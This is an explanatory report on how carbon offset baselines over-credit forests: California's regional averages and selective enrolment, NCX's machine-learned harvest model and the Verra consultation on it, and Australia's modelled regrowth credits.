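Suppose every owner would keep the forest exactly as it is even without the payments, so the true benefit is zero everywhere. For each forest, let e be its carbon stock minus the regional average, in tonnes per hectare. The rule credits e, and all of it is excess. If the average is correct, e has a mean of zero across the region. Suppose e also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the state enrolled every forest and added the positive and negative values together, the total would be zero.

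Voluntary entry breaks this cancellation, because owners enrol only where e is positive. That is half of all forests, so the average excess among them is

E[e | e > 0] = 2 × ∫₀^∞ e f(e) de = s√(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

where f is the normal density. With a spread of 20 tonnes per hectare, the enrolled forests receive an average of 16 tonnes per hectare that they did not earn, although the regional average contains no error at all.

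Owners may not know e exactly. Suppose they see only a signal z, such as the age of their trees, scaled to have a mean of zero and a spread of 1. If the correlation between z and e is r, the expected value of e for a given z is r × s × z. Owners enrol land where z is positive. On that land z averages 0.8, so the expected excess is 0.8rs. With r at 0.5 and s at 20, that is 8 tonnes per hectare.

This second result assumes that owners who guess wrong are charged for the shortfall. California gives a forest below the average no initial credits, but it does not charge the owner. If shortfalls count as zero, the excess per enrolled hectare becomes 0.4s(1 + r), which is 12 tonnes in the same example and 8 tonnes even if owners choose blindly. In California, r must be close to 1, because the state publishes the averages and owners can hire a forester to measure their stock before committing.

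A more accurate baseline shrinks the excess in proportion to s, but removes it only if the error is zero for every forest. A learned baseline would have the same problem.

The assumption of zero benefit is harsh. Suppose instead that the credits for a real improvement in management would exceed its cost by the equivalent of 20 tonnes per hectare. Owners would then enrol unless the regional average reduced their credits by more than 20 tonnes per hectare. About 84% would join, and the average excess would fall from 16 tonnes to 5.8. Selection therefore produces the most excess credits where the payment barely affects what owners do.

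### Rebuilding the averages by species

To find out how much of this happened, Badgley and colleagues transcribed the projects' public records, most of which existed only as PDFs. The records list each project's tree species. The team trained a classifier on the Forest Service's plots to match a mix of species to forest types, and used it to calculate a new average for each project from plots with similar trees in the same region. They then recalculated the credits under California's own formula, changing only the floor. As a check, they had first closely reproduced the official averages and the number of credits issued.

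For the 65 projects with enough data, the team estimated net over-crediting of 30.0 million tonnes, or 29.4% of the 102 million initial credits, with a 90% interval of 20.1% to 37.8%. The excess was worth about $410 million at the market price of the time. It was larger than the programme's reserve against fire and other losses, which held 24.6 million credits in October 2020.

The official averages fail in more than one way, as three projects show.

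| Project | Main trees | What the official average includes | Estimated excess (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR189, northern California | Tanoak and Douglas fir | Drier, thinner forest such as ponderosa pine | 50.1% (31.5% to 68.6%) |
| ACR361, coastal Alaska | Sitka spruce | Cottonwood and paper birch | 13.4% (−8.4% to 36.7%) |
| CAR1183, New Mexico | Douglas fir and ponderosa pine | Pinyon and juniper woodland | 100% |

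The New Mexico project entered under a rule whose table mistakenly listed the average for its category as zero, so any forest in that category would have qualified for initial credits. The project received 4.4 million of these credits. CARB later raised the average to about 22 tonnes per hectare.

The official average for the Southern Cascades, the region with the most projects, is misleading even if every plot is correct. The region combines three areas where mixed conifer forest averages about 372, 298 and 249 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare (converted from acres), and the official figure for all three is 301. Projects cluster in the wet western area, where the average is 372. A 1,000-hectare forest with average carbon for that area would be eligible for about 71,000 credits before deductions, worth nearly $1 million at the price the team used, without its owner doing anything unusual.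 The rules allowed areas to be combined only if this changed the average by no more than about 10%, but here it lowered the western figure by 19%.

Badgley and colleagues do not claim that every owner set out to exploit the averages. Their estimate does not depend on owners' motives, because an owner who enrols a dense forest in good faith receives the same excess credits.

The replacement averages are also estimates. The classifier makes mistakes, and some forest types have few plots. In one part of coastal Alaska, 79 plots supported more than 9.5 million initial credits. The interval for the Alaskan project is wide because there are so few plots.

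An excess of 29.4% corresponds to an over-crediting ratio of about 1.4, far below the ratios for tropical projects, but the two kinds of study measure different things. The tropical studies tested whether the projects prevented clearing. Badgley and colleagues corrected the regional average but kept California's assumption that the owner would have logged the forest down to it. If the owner would have kept the forest standing, the other 70% of the credits represent no carbon benefit either. The credits could also understate the benefit if the owner would have logged below the average, since the rules give no credit for preventing that.

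Leakage, or logging that moves elsewhere, is a separate source of excess credits. *The California Air Resources Board’s US Forest offset protocol underestimates leakage* examines 36 projects and concludes that 82% of their credits, about 80 million, probably do not represent real reductions because of how the rules account for leakage. Adding this figure to the 29.4% would count many of the same credits twice.

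### Harvests and growth in enrolled forests

Satellites can provide some evidence of whether owners would have logged their forests down to the average. Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, studied all 37 improved-management projects in California. They used two carbon maps covering 1986 to 2017 and a map of harvests up to 2021, all built from Landsat images with 30-metre pixels. They compared the projects with private forest within 2 kilometres of each project, all private forest in the wider region, and a third group matched on temperature, rainfall and site productivity.

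The projects differed from other forests well before the programme began. These are averages for 1986 to 2012, in tonnes of carbon (not carbon dioxide) per hectare.

| | Projects | Private forest within 2 km | All private forest in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal stock | 123.0 | 97.5 | 78.0 |
| Coastal change per year | +1.30 | +0.95 | +0.82 |
| Interior stock | 91.2 | 66.5 | 50.6 |
| Interior change per year | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

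Coastal projects held 58% more carbon than the region as a whole, which is what selective enrolment would produce. They also gained more carbon each year, but only because they started with more. Carbon in all three coastal groups grew by 1.0% to 1.1% a year, as forests recovered from heavy logging in the 1950s to 1970s.

The private forests next to the coastal projects held 25% more carbon than the regional average, and their carbon stocks grew over 27 years. This fits poorly with California's baseline, which assumes that without a project, owners would log dense forest down to the average. Individual owners may have logged heavily, but owners as a group did not cut dense forest back to that level.

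Coffield and colleagues then compared the 16 projects that had started by 2014 before and after enrolment. On their main carbon map, 12 of the 16 gained carbon more slowly after enrolment, and none sped up by a statistically significant amount. Carbon gains also slowed in nearby forests, during a period of drought, fire and tree disease. Harvesting rose slightly on large timber companies' projects and fell slightly on the others, but neither change was statistically significant.

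The timber company Green Diamond drew an intricate boundary around stands that were 35% tanoak and 4% redwood by carbon, while the rest of its land was 18% tanoak and 25% redwood. Redwood is valuable timber and tanoak is not, so the company enrolled trees it had less reason to cut. Another timber company, Sierra Pacific Industries, enrolled or proposed to enrol land that it had harvested 27% more than its other California land between 1986 and 2012, so those forests were likely to regrow with or without credits.

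The study counts both patterns against the projects, which is open to question. Low past harvests suggest that nobody was going to log the forest, and this argument is strong in Green Diamond's case because the species data support it. The Sierra Pacific evidence is weaker, because high past harvests can mean that a forest is recovering, but also that its owner logs it regularly and would do so again. The researchers acknowledge that such land may simply be more productive.

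The test of behaviour after enrolment also has limits. It covers only three to five years of carbon data and seven to nine years of harvests, while the programme credits changes over a century. The harvest map records where logging occurred but not how much wood was removed, and it detects clear-cuts better than thinning. With only 16 projects, the test could easily miss a modest reduction in logging.

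Projects reported growth of 1.97 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, about 2.4 times what either carbon map showed. The maps may miss growth in dense stands because of saturation. But the projects' figures rely on growth models for up to 12 years between field surveys, and those models leave out the effects of drought. The study cannot establish which source is more accurate, though map errors matter less when comparing projects with neighbouring forests measured the same way.

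Three of the researchers, including Badgley, also worked on the study of regional averages, so the two studies are not fully independent, though they use different data and test different assumptions. Stapp and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion, judging by the title of their 2023 paper, *Little evidence of management change in California's forest offset program*. Scientists who commented on Washington State's new forest rules cited that paper together with Coffield and colleagues' work.

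### The regulator's reply

CARB rejected the criticism in 2021. A spokesman quoted in Science Friday's *The Climate Solution Actually Adding Millions Of Tons Of CO2* denied that landowners were gaming the system or that the estimates were inflated, and pointed out that each version of the rules had gone through public review. His point about public review does not address whether a Sitka spruce forest should be compared with birch.

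CARB's more substantial objection was that Badgley and colleagues had judged the programme by their own definition of additionality. Under the state's definition, it argued in a letter reproduced in ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigation*, "any increase above that baseline is additional and creditable".

That sentence does not settle the matter, because California's regulations require a conservative business-as-usual scenario, one more likely to understate the climate benefit than to overstate it. A floor of zero for a forest in New Mexico fails that test, and so does an average that most enrolled forests exceed for natural reasons. If the sentence did settle the matter, the baseline would be correct by definition, and no evidence about forests could show over-crediting.

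CARB (2021) also stressed in an FAQ that credits are based on each project's actual carbon stocks, and that this ensures the credits are real. Field measurements do establish that the carbon is there, but the dispute is about the baseline.

The best defence of the floor is Pacific Forest Trust's *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California’s forest offsets* (2021). The conservation group argues that a well-stocked forest will not necessarily stay that way, and cites the Pacific Lumber Company, whose old redwoods were logged much faster after a corporate takeover. Dense forest is what a new owner in need of cash would cut. The group adds that the Forest Service's plots are the only consistent national data, and that the floor stops developers from claiming they would have cut below their neighbours' average.

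The risk is real, but the rule awards credits as if the logging were certain. If one in ten owners of dense forest would otherwise log down to the average, about a tenth of the initial credits represent carbon that the programme saved. All of the credits would be justified only if nearly every owner would otherwise act as Pacific Lumber did, and Coffield and colleagues' comparison with neighbouring forests shows no sign of that. The point about data is fair, but it does not favour the official averages, because Badgley and colleagues used the same plots and grouped them differently.

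Supporters have continued to describe the programme as cautious. The Climate Trust's *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022) reports that speakers at a CARB workshop found the regional averages effective as minimum baselines and thought contributions to the wildfire reserve were probably too high. Caution in one part of the calculation can compensate for over-crediting in another, but a generous reserve does not show that the credited carbon would have been lost without the programme.

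### The rules in late 2026

California still uses the forest protocol it adopted in 2015. A law passed in 2025, now section 38562.3 of the California Health and Safety Code, requires CARB to report to the legislature on offsets by 31 December 2026 and to update every offset protocol by 1 January 2029, using the best available science. CARB must then review the protocols by 2034 and every five years after that. The report must cover ways to make in-state projects more attractive, but the law does not list over-crediting or selective enrolment among its topics. Until the update, new projects can still earn credits for carbon stocks above the 2015 averages.

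In a November 2025 notice, CARB (2025) reported that some auditors were no longer examining baselines after a project's first full verification. It told them to do so at the second, which is usually the last chance to catch a mistake before the baseline becomes fixed. This check could expose an unrealistic harvest scenario but not selective enrolment, because auditors compare the scenario with the state's average and have no mandate to question the average itself.

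Investors are still buying forests for the programme. Megaw (2026), in *Investor Buys 9,300 Acres of Southern Oregon Forest to Sell Carbon Credits*, reports that the investment firm New Forests bought about 3,800 hectares of mostly Douglas fir in November, after acquiring some 17,800 hectares in Washington State in June. The firm has not estimated how many credits the Oregon land will earn, so it is too early to tell whether they would be excessive. But a buyer can compare many properties with the published averages before choosing one, which allows much more selection than when a family decides whether to enrol its own woods.

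Washington State, which had copied California's protocol, replaced it in June 2026. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Adopted revisions to Ecology’s US Forest Offset protocol* (2026) describes the changes, several of which apply at or near enrolment.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for dense private forest | May fall to the regional average | Also at most 20% below the initial stock |
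| Credits for the initial stock | At once | Normally spread over 10 years |
| Baseline lasts for | 25 years | 10 years, then recalculated |
| Land to enrol | Owner draws the boundary | All the owner's forest in the same small watershed, with exceptions |
| Assumed leakage | 20% | 40% |

Washington's limit on how far a baseline can fall below a forest's initial stock reduces the largest windfalls but doesn't affect smaller ones. In the invented example of a forest with 500 tonnes per hectare and a regional average of 300, the owner could claim 200 tonnes per hectare in California before deductions. In Washington the baseline cannot fall below 400, so the owner could claim 100, normally at about 10 a year. If the forest had 350 tonnes, the average would be only 14% below the initial stock, so the limit would not apply and the owner could claim 50 tonnes in either state.

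The department's statistical argument for the 20% figure is doubtful. The 90% confidence interval around a typical average extends about 20% either way, and the department infers that another sample of forest would fall in that range about nine times in ten. That interval describes how precisely the average is known, and individual forests vary far more. The limit may still be sensible as a cap on credits, but the data do not show that forests more than 20% above the average are rare.

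Spreading the credits over ten years has a clearer benefit, because the state will not have issued all of them if an owner withdraws or the evidence changes. Washington allows faster crediting for projects that are under 1,000 acres (about 400 hectares) or have an existing management plan that supports a faster harvest.

Badgley took part in the department's technical working group. In a comment in its *Concise Explanatory Statement* (2026), he said the new rules made non-additional credits less likely, but objected that the reserve's 12% cap on assumed wildfire risk lacked scientific support. The department replied that it knew of no data on the absolute risk over 100 years and had ranked areas by relative risk. It expects average contributions to the reserve to rise from 15.4% to 19.6%. Another group of scientists asked the department to recalculate baselines every five years. It declined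 because many of the underlying plots are measured only once a decade.

The difference between the two states may soon matter more because California decided in September to go ahead with linking its carbon market to Washington's (CalMatters, *California's carbon market changed this year*, 2026).

### Remedies at the point of enrolment

Finer averages are the most obvious remedy. EDF's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* describes work led by Nina Randazzo that adjusts baselines for both geography and tree species, and Washington now publishes averages by ecological region and forest type. Finer averages reduce s but leave fewer plots in each group. If plots vary with a standard deviation of 150 tonnes per hectare, the standard error is 7.5 tonnes for an average of 400 plots and 30 tonnes for an average of 25. Owners can exploit a sampling error just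 as they exploit a coarse boundary, since they can measure their own forest and compare it with the published figure. The denser forests within each group will also still be the ones that enrol.

Requiring owners to enrol more of their land directly limits selection. Washington introduced its watershed rule to stop owners from moving their harvests to the next stand, but the rule also prevents a boundary as selective as Green Diamond's. If an owner must enrol four equal parcels with independent errors, the spread of the average error halves, and so does the excess, from 16 tonnes to 8 in the example. But if all four lie in the wet west of the Southern Cascades, they share the same error, and the rule does little to reduce the excess. Owners can also still choose among watersheds.

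A registry could instead raise the floor by a safety margin. With s at 20, a margin of 20 tonnes cuts the share of zero-benefit forests that gain from enrolling from 50% to 16%, and the total excess falls by about 79%. The forests that still enrol are the extreme cases, so they receive an average of 10.5 unearned tonnes per hectare. The margin also makes good projects less likely to earn any credits. For an owner who would really add 15 tonnes per hectare, the chance falls from 77% to 40%.

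Washington also guards against owners who log heavily, enrol and then sell credits for the regrowth. It now sets a "high stocking reference", based on how much carbon the land held in the past, for all private projects of this type. ACR, a registry that serves California's programme, warned that this might discourage people from buying land solely to enrol it. Discouraging these buyers would be harmful if they manage forests better than the sellers did, but helpful if they mainly look for land that the averages over-reward.

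The most radical proposals would no longer leave the choice of forests entirely to the market. Mulkern (2025) reports in *California should end its emissions offset program, researchers say* that Barbara Haya and Stephan Lezak of the University of California, Berkeley, urged lawmakers to replace offsets altogether. Pacific Forest Trust now criticises the programme's protocols for going a decade without a scientific update, but its *Improving CARB Offset Protocols* (2026) would keep the programme and add a second kind of credit. State agencies and land trusts would pick valuable forests and pay willing owners for permanent conservation easements, which are legal restrictions that also bind later owners. The state would sell the resulting credits and use the money for more easements.

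Investors could not choose the forests for these new credits, but they could still search the country for forests with more carbon than the average and enrol them in the existing programme. Easements would also be voluntary, and owners who never meant to log would accept the lowest price for one. The state would also sell credits, so higher carbon estimates would give it more money to spend on conservation.

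## Predicting timber harvests with a learned model

California's programme compares each forest with a regional average. Natural Capital Exchange (NCX), an American company formerly called SilviaTerra, tried to replace such averages with a learned model that predicted how much of each property's timber would be cut in the coming year. It paid landowners to postpone logging for that year and sold the delay as carbon credits. NCX's patent, *On-demand estimation of potential carbon credit production for a forested area*, presents the procedure partly as an answer to California's programme, which it calls possibly vulnerable to adverse selection.

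The blog Upstream Carbon (2023) describes how NCX grew. A 2019 pilot with Microsoft enrolled 20 landowners in western Pennsylvania, with about 16 hectares each. NCX raised $20 million in 2021 and $50 million in 2022. Microsoft, Shell and South Pole agreed to buy credits only if Verra listed the projects, so NCX needed Verra to approve its method.

Verra opened the draft to public comment in March and April 2022 and later published 285 numbered entries with NCX's replies. These describe the model and its possible faults in detail, but they are allegations and answers, not findings. No auditor checked the replies. Some of the critics, such as Finite Carbon and Bluesource, develop longer-term forest projects and were competing with NCX for landowners.

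### From base map to credit

A landowner first gave NCX the boundaries of a property. The company looked the land up on its base map, which combines satellite images with field plots to estimate the number, size and species of the trees. A second model, the "business as usual" model, predicted how much of that timber the owner would cut in the next year without payment. NCX reported the number of credits the property could earn, and the owner offered a price. If NCX accepted the bid, the owner left the timber standing for a year. NCX then checked the forest again, and the owner earned credits only if the trees were still there. To limit leakage, owners had to enrol all their forest in the programme area.

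In simplified notation, the draft calculated the postponed emissions as:

deferred carbon = C₁ − C₀ × (1 + g) × (1 − h)

C₀ and C₁ are the carbon stocks at the start and end of the year, g is the growth rate, and h is the share of the timber that the model predicts the owner will cut. Suppose a property holds 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, growth is negligible and h is 5%. If the owner cuts nothing, the deferred carbon is 40,000 − 38,000, or 2,000 tonnes. If the model had predicted 10%, the deferred carbon would be 4,000 tonnes. As Kyle Holland of EP Carbon pointed out in the consultation, the credit is essentially the predicted harvest share multiplied by the stock.

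The draft also treated all harvested carbon as if it were emitted immediately. NCASI, a research organisation for the forest industry, calculated that of 100 tonnes harvested from southern pine, only about 54 would be emitted in the first year, even if all the branches left behind decayed immediately. The rest would be in lumber and other products. On those figures, the draft nearly doubled the benefit, an error unrelated to machine learning. NCX said its revised method would count wood products and make a larger deduction for leakage. The draft had set that deduction at 10%, while several commenters put leakage near 100% for so short a delay.

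### Turning one year into a permanent tonne

A tonne-year is one tonne of carbon dioxide stored for one year. Tonne-year accounting converts tonne-years into ordinary credits, so that storing many tonnes briefly counts as much as storing one tonne permanently. The simplest conversion treats 100 years of storage as permanent and requires 100 tonne-years for each credit.

NCX argued that a credit should require fewer tonne-years. Later climate damage has a lower present value, so the company applied a net discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a one-year delay is worth 1 − 1/1.03, or 2.9% of the damage from a tonne, and a 100-year delay is worth 94.8%. The second figure is about 33 times the first, so one credit would require about 33 tonne-years, close to the ratio of 30 that one commenter attributed to NCX. Bluesource complained that the ratio had already moved from 17 to 44 to 100. The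 same harvest prediction for the invented property would earn 118, 45 or 20 credits under those three ratios.

Many commenters rejected the conversion at any ratio. Barbara Haya of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that brief storage only delays warming to a time when temperatures will be higher and each tonne may do more damage. NCX conceded that its ratio expresses economic value, not physical equivalence. The difference matters for an offset because the buyer's emissions stay in the atmosphere long after the landowner is free to log. In *CMW response tonne year accounting* (2022), Carbon Market Watch accepts that a large temporary cut in emissions could in theory help avoid a climate tipping point, but doubts that tonne-year accounting would lead to much extra storage.

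The one-year term had advantages. NCX sold credits only after the year had passed, so a later fire could not undo what the buyer had paid for, and the draft required no reserve. Small landowners who would never sign a 40- or 100-year contract could also take part.

### The harvest model

NCX trained its model on the US Forest Service's inventory plots, which crews remeasure every five to ten years. Plots that lost trees to logging between visits served as examples of harvests. The inputs included timber prices, the locations of roads and mills, terrain and surveys of woodland owners. The company described the model as hierarchical, with partial pooling across forest types. The effect of distance to a mill, for example, can differ between pine and oak, but the estimate for a type with few plots is pulled towards the pattern in the others. The draft applied the model to units of half a hectare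 or less, and NCX adjusted the results for local limits on logging.

NCX built its model on a study by Prestemon and Wear (2000) of harvest decisions in North Carolina. Daniel Hudnut of Wagner Forest Management objected that the study predicted only whether a harvest occurred, not how much wood was removed, and that it described one coastal region in the 1990s. NCX replied that it had extended the work to other regions and to partial harvests. CarbonPlan, a non-profit research group, pointed to a 2017 paper by Thompson and colleagues that NCX itself had cited, which found "little predictive information" in inventory, census and survey data about when private woodland owners log. Many owners log to pay for an unexpected expense.

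A model can predict the total harvest correctly even if it cannot predict which owners will log, just as a life insurer can predict total deaths without knowing who will die. But Jim Hourdequin of the Lyme Timber Company noted that an insurer loses money when it misjudges its customers, while neither the buyer nor the seller of a carbon credit loses money from a similar mistake. The predicted total is also right only if the owners who enrol resemble those who do not, which is doubtful because enrolment is selective.

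Annual contracts allow a second kind of selection, because owners can choose which years to enrol. Bob Berti, a forester, described a client whose woodland he had logged four times in 60 years, roughly every 15 years. Suppose a model gives such an owner a 1-in-15 chance of harvesting each year, which is correct on average. If she enrols for 14 years and drops out for the year in which she logs, she sells credits for 14/15 of a harvest without postponing anything. NCX replied to similar complaints that it recalculated the risk every year and would find little timber at risk just after a harvest. This would reduce the excess, but the owner could still time her enrolment around logging plans that the model had no data on.

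Hudnut had enrolled his own woodlot in New York. He wrote that he had no plans to log it that year and that the payment would change nothing. NCX pointed to its contract, in which owners affirm that they are willing to harvest the volume they are paid to leave. But an owner can be willing to sell timber at some price without planning to sell it. Hudnut's account shows that owners with no plans to log could enroll, but not how many did.

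Carbon Market Watch found a simpler way to inflate the prediction. The draft let a developer set the chance of harvest at 100% wherever someone held an option to buy the timber, so an owner and a buyer could sign an option that neither expected to be used. CarbonPlan added that an owner who has sold an option no longer decides whether to log. NCX answered that it had reworded the clause so that the option holder, who need not be the landowner, could earn the credits. This change addresses CarbonPlan's objection, but an owner and a buyer could still sign a sham option.

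### The eight-year-old plantation

William Sonnenfeld of WillSonn Advisory alleged that a landowner in the South had sold a one-year deferral through NCX on a pine plantation only eight years old. Owners there usually wait at least 24 years before the final harvest, so unless a storm or fire had ruined the stand, there was no logging to postpone. He also noted that the model's listed inputs did not include tree age.

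NCX did not directly confirm or deny the sale. It replied that its rules treat timber too small to sell as having no risk of harvest, and that the requirement to enrol all eligible land can make young stands appear to earn credits. Both accounts could be true if the plantation was enrolled but added nothing to the owner's total. The consultation record does not include the property's credit calculation, which would settle the question.

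### When a change is larger than its error

Sonnenfeld also questioned whether a one-year change could be measured at all. If two estimates of the standing timber are each accurate to within 8%, he argued, a difference of less than 16% between them is not statistically significant. Two such estimates can certainly differ by chance, but his threshold is too strict. It assumes that one estimate is as far too high as the other is too low. Independent errors combine less severely, as they do when an analyst compares two carbon maps:

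√(8² + 8²) ≈ 11%

Errors shared by both surveys, such as those from using the same plots and tree equations, lower the threshold further, to about 5% at a correlation of 0.8.

The complaint still holds after the correction. On the invented property, independent errors of 8% give a margin of about 4,400 tonnes on a deferral of 2,000. Hudnut made a stronger version of the argument, about growth. The draft accepted errors of 10% in each survey, while timber stocks in northern New England grow by 2% to 5% a year. The threshold would be 14% for independent surveys, and even with a correlation of 0.8 it would be 6%, which is more than a year's growth. He proposed applying the accuracy requirement to the change in stock instead of to the two stocks. Verra's *VM0045 Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories* takes this approach for longer projects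 by measuring change on permanent plots.

Permanent plots have their own weakness, because crews must mark them to find them again. NCX's draft called for flagging or steel bars, and Sonnenfeld warned that an owner could tell loggers to spare the marked trees. If the loggers thinned the rest of the forest by 10%, the plots would show no loss. NCX replied that it watched for harvests mainly by satellite. This works well for clear-cuts, but satellites detect thinning less reliably, as the harvest maps in California showed.

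No survey can check h, because it is a baseline. If the model predicts a harvest of 5% and the right figure is 2.5%, half the credits represent no carbon benefit, however well NCX measured the trees. Holland noted that related estimates by Prestemon and Wear were uncertain by more than 100% in some cases. The draft based its uncertainty deduction on the field plots and set a minimum of 1.5% to cover all other sources of uncertainty. NCX agreed to include the model's uncertainty in a revised deduction, though this would not remove the effect of selective enrolment.

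### Auditing an undisclosed or changing model

The draft described the kind of model a developer should build and listed example inputs, but omitted the fitted coefficients and the complete formulas, so Sonnenfeld could not calculate the credits for a property of his own. Forest Carbon Works, another developer, quoted Verra's existing rules, which require models to be publicly available and tested by a competent organisation. An expert panel had approved NCX's general approach, but the International Emissions Trading Association complained that the panel's findings were not public.

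The draft set no minimum accuracy for the harvest model, and Carbon Direct concluded that it gave independent auditors no way to examine the model's quality. An auditor could have confirmed that NCX ran its model and that the trees were standing, but not that 5% was a reasonable prediction. Carbon Direct proposed that developers publish the model's coefficients and a measure of fit, and use a harvest estimate one standard deviation below the mean.

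Tom Colgan, a forester in Maine, raised the related problem of how an auditor could know that the developer had applied its benchmark consistently when the draft let the developer revise it. Revisions are often legitimate, since a mill may close or timber prices may fall. But two versions of the model could fit past harvests equally well while one predicts 4% for the enrolled land and the other predicts 6%. A developer that can choose between them after seeing who has enrolled can raise its credits by half. An auditor could rule this out if the developer had to deposit the code, data and coefficients before enrolment opened and use that version for the whole year.

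NCX promised documentation and performance figures. Its best defence was that a one-year prediction can soon be tested, whereas California's harvest scenarios run for a century. Hudnut pointed out that the company already had a comparison group, the owners whose bids it had not accepted. If the model predicted that 5% of 1,000 such owners would log, about 50 should do so, with a margin of about 14 either way. These owners had asked for more money, so they were probably more likely to log than the owners NCX paid. If even they logged much less than predicted, the credits would almost certainly be inflated. If they logged much more than predicted, the result would be less conclusive, for the same reason.

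### Verra's decision and what followed

The harvest model never reached that test at Verra. On 22 June 2022, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra delays adopting tonne-year accounting for forestry credits* (2022), the registry declined to adopt tonne-year accounting. Verra said it would not go ahead "at this time" and might reconsider after another consultation. NCX's method depended on tonne-year accounting, so Verra stopped work on it. A note on the published comments gives this as the reason the method would not be updated or sent to an auditor. Verra therefore neither approved nor rejected the learned baseline. Its decision is not evidence that the model over-credited, and the record lacks the harvest data that could show it did not.

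NCX told commenters that it would continue independently and increase transparency "rather than following an expert review process". In November 2022 it opened a public code repository (NCX, 2022). The repository's index record lists the text of the method, the comments with replies, and the carbon accounting software, but not the harvest model or the promised performance figures. With only the listed contents, an outsider could check how NCX turned a predicted harvest into credits but could not check the prediction itself.

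The company also cut its staff by 30% after Verra's decision, according to Upstream Carbon, which reproduces an email that NCX sent to landowners in April 2023. NCX announced that it would not run a nationwide enrolment that year, but would offer individual projects, such as reforestation, biodiversity or harvest deferral, where a buyer wanted them. It would complete the deferrals already under way, and it advised owners to manage their land as they saw fit, "including harvesting if that is due".

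## Crediting modelled regrowth in Australia

Verra never issued credits based on NCX's harvest model, but Australia's government has issued more than 60 million based on a growth model. They go to human-induced regeneration projects, in which landholders change their grazing or clearing so that native forest can grow back. The government's FullCAM simulation estimates how much the new trees grow, so no one has to measure them to calculate the credits. Satellite images and site visits are used to check that forest is returning. Independent researchers have found far less growth than the credits imply, but the regulator and the companies that run the projects dispute the researchers' maps and methods.

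### A growth curve in place of measurement

FullCAM, short for Full Carbon Accounting Model, also estimates land emissions for Australia's national greenhouse accounts. For regrowing forest it uses a simple curve:

aboveground biomass after a years = M × e^(−23.81/a)

M is the most woody biomass that native vegetation could hold at the site. Scientists estimate M from physical conditions and calibrate the estimate with measurements of intact vegetation. The curve shows growth starting slowly, reaching its fastest rate after about 12 years and then tapering off. The model uses fixed ratios to add roots and debris.

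FullCAM is a calibrated process model, not a machine-learning system. But a registry that credited growth with a neural network could face the same problem as the Australian scheme, where payment follows the model's output and the observations meant to check that output are coarse. The checks determine whether a piece of land stays in the scheme, but they don't produce a second estimate of its carbon.

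The government wrote the model, but developers supply some of its inputs, including the area that is regenerating and the date when regrowth began. If regrowth begins in the year of registration, the curve reaches 9.2% of M after ten years of crediting. If it began three years earlier, the same ten years cover a steeper part of the curve and yield 16.0% of M, or 73% more credits. An early date is legitimate if young trees were already growing, but those trees may not have needed the project. Macintosh, Evans and colleagues report in *Non-compliance and under-performance in Australian human-induced regeneration projects* (2024) that most projects registered before April 2016 had backdated starting dates.

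In May 2024, 467 registered human-induced regeneration projects covered 42 million hectares, more than 5% of Australia. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Human-induced regeneration method* (2025), the fullest official defence of these projects, explains that they use a model because measuring carbon directly over such large areas would be expensive.

### How the credits reach companies

A developer typically reports every 3 to 12 months. The regulator subtracts 5% from the modelled growth as insurance against fire and drought, and another 20% if the developer has promised to protect the trees for 25 years instead of 100. It then issues one credit for each remaining tonne of carbon dioxide.

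The developer can sell the credits to the government, which has spent about A$300 million on them, or to companies that exceed their emissions limits under the Safeguard Mechanism. Companies can use as many credits as they like, and the current price is about A$38, according to The Point's *Phantom forests and a carbon price that isn’t* (2026), an opinion article on a website run by the Australia Institute think tank.

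### Eligible land and regeneration checks

The rules define forest as an area of at least 0.2 hectares where trees 2 metres or taller have crowns covering at least 20% of the ground. Land can earn credits only if it had no forest in the ten years before the project but could become forest. Livestock, feral animals, weeds or clearing must have held the trees back during those years. The regrowing trees must also be roughly the same age. The regrowth must either result from the project's activities or have needed them to become forest.

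The developer maps the parts of the property that meet these conditions, which average 36% of a project's area. The regulator checks this map during the first five years and checks for regrowth between the sixth and tenth years, then every five years. Land can pass a regrowth check in one of three ways:

- its canopy has grown by 5 percentage points in five years;
- its canopy meets a minimum for its age; or
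- it has enough young trees that could form a forest when mature.

If an area fails, the developer must pause its modelled growth or remove it, along with the credits it has earned.

After a review committee raised concerns about how little regrowth was visible, the government added a final test in late 2018. It requires at least 90% of the credited land to become forest within 15 years. For projects registered before 15 August 2018, the 15 years generally run from registration, even if the modelled growth began earlier. Some of these projects therefore have more than 20 years of modelled growth before the test applies.

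### One cell, modelled and observed

Suppose a 100-hectare cell has an M of 50 tonnes per hectare, and roots and debris add another 50%. Half of this dry matter is carbon, so each tonne corresponds to about 1.83 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The modelled regrowth starts in 2010, and scattered old trees already cover 7% of the cell.

| Years of growth | Modelled carbon (tonnes of CO₂ per hectare) | Minimum canopy at the corresponding check |
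|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 7.5% in every 100 hectares |
| 10 | 12.7 | 10% in every 10 hectares |
| 15 | 28.1 | 20% on 90% of 0.2-hectare plots |

Field research cited by Macintosh and colleagues suggests that regrowth in these landscapes reaches 20% canopy, the threshold for a forest, when it holds 13.2 to 20.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. After ten years the model has credited 12.7 tonnes per hectare, almost enough for a forest, but the check requires only 10% canopy. Old trees count towards that 10%, so three percentage points of new canopy are enough to pass. If carbon rises in proportion to canopy, that much new growth holds only 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare.

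By 2023 the model estimates 22 tonnes per hectare, or 2,200 tonnes for the cell, which earns 1,650 credits under a 25-year commitment. Growth of that size should cover more than 20% of the ground, bringing total canopy to at least 27%. Suppose a satellite map shows that canopy has risen from 7% to only 14%. Those seven percentage points of new canopy represent about 5 to 7 tonnes per hectare, so the model overstates the growth by a factor of three to five. If canopy on similar land nearby rose by half as much, the project caused only half the growth, and the factor doubles.

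These invented figures are close to the averages that Macintosh and colleagues report for 116 real projects. The projects were credited with growth of 22.1 tonnes per hectare, and their canopy cover rose from 7.1% at the start to 13.3% in 2023. The team calculated that it should have reached at least 30.4%.

### Two studies of canopy cover

An earlier 2024 study by the same team covered 182 projects, which had received 27.4 million credits by mid-2022. The researchers used the government's national map of woody vegetation, which sorts 25-metre pixels into forest, sparse woody cover (5% to 19% canopy) and non-woody land.

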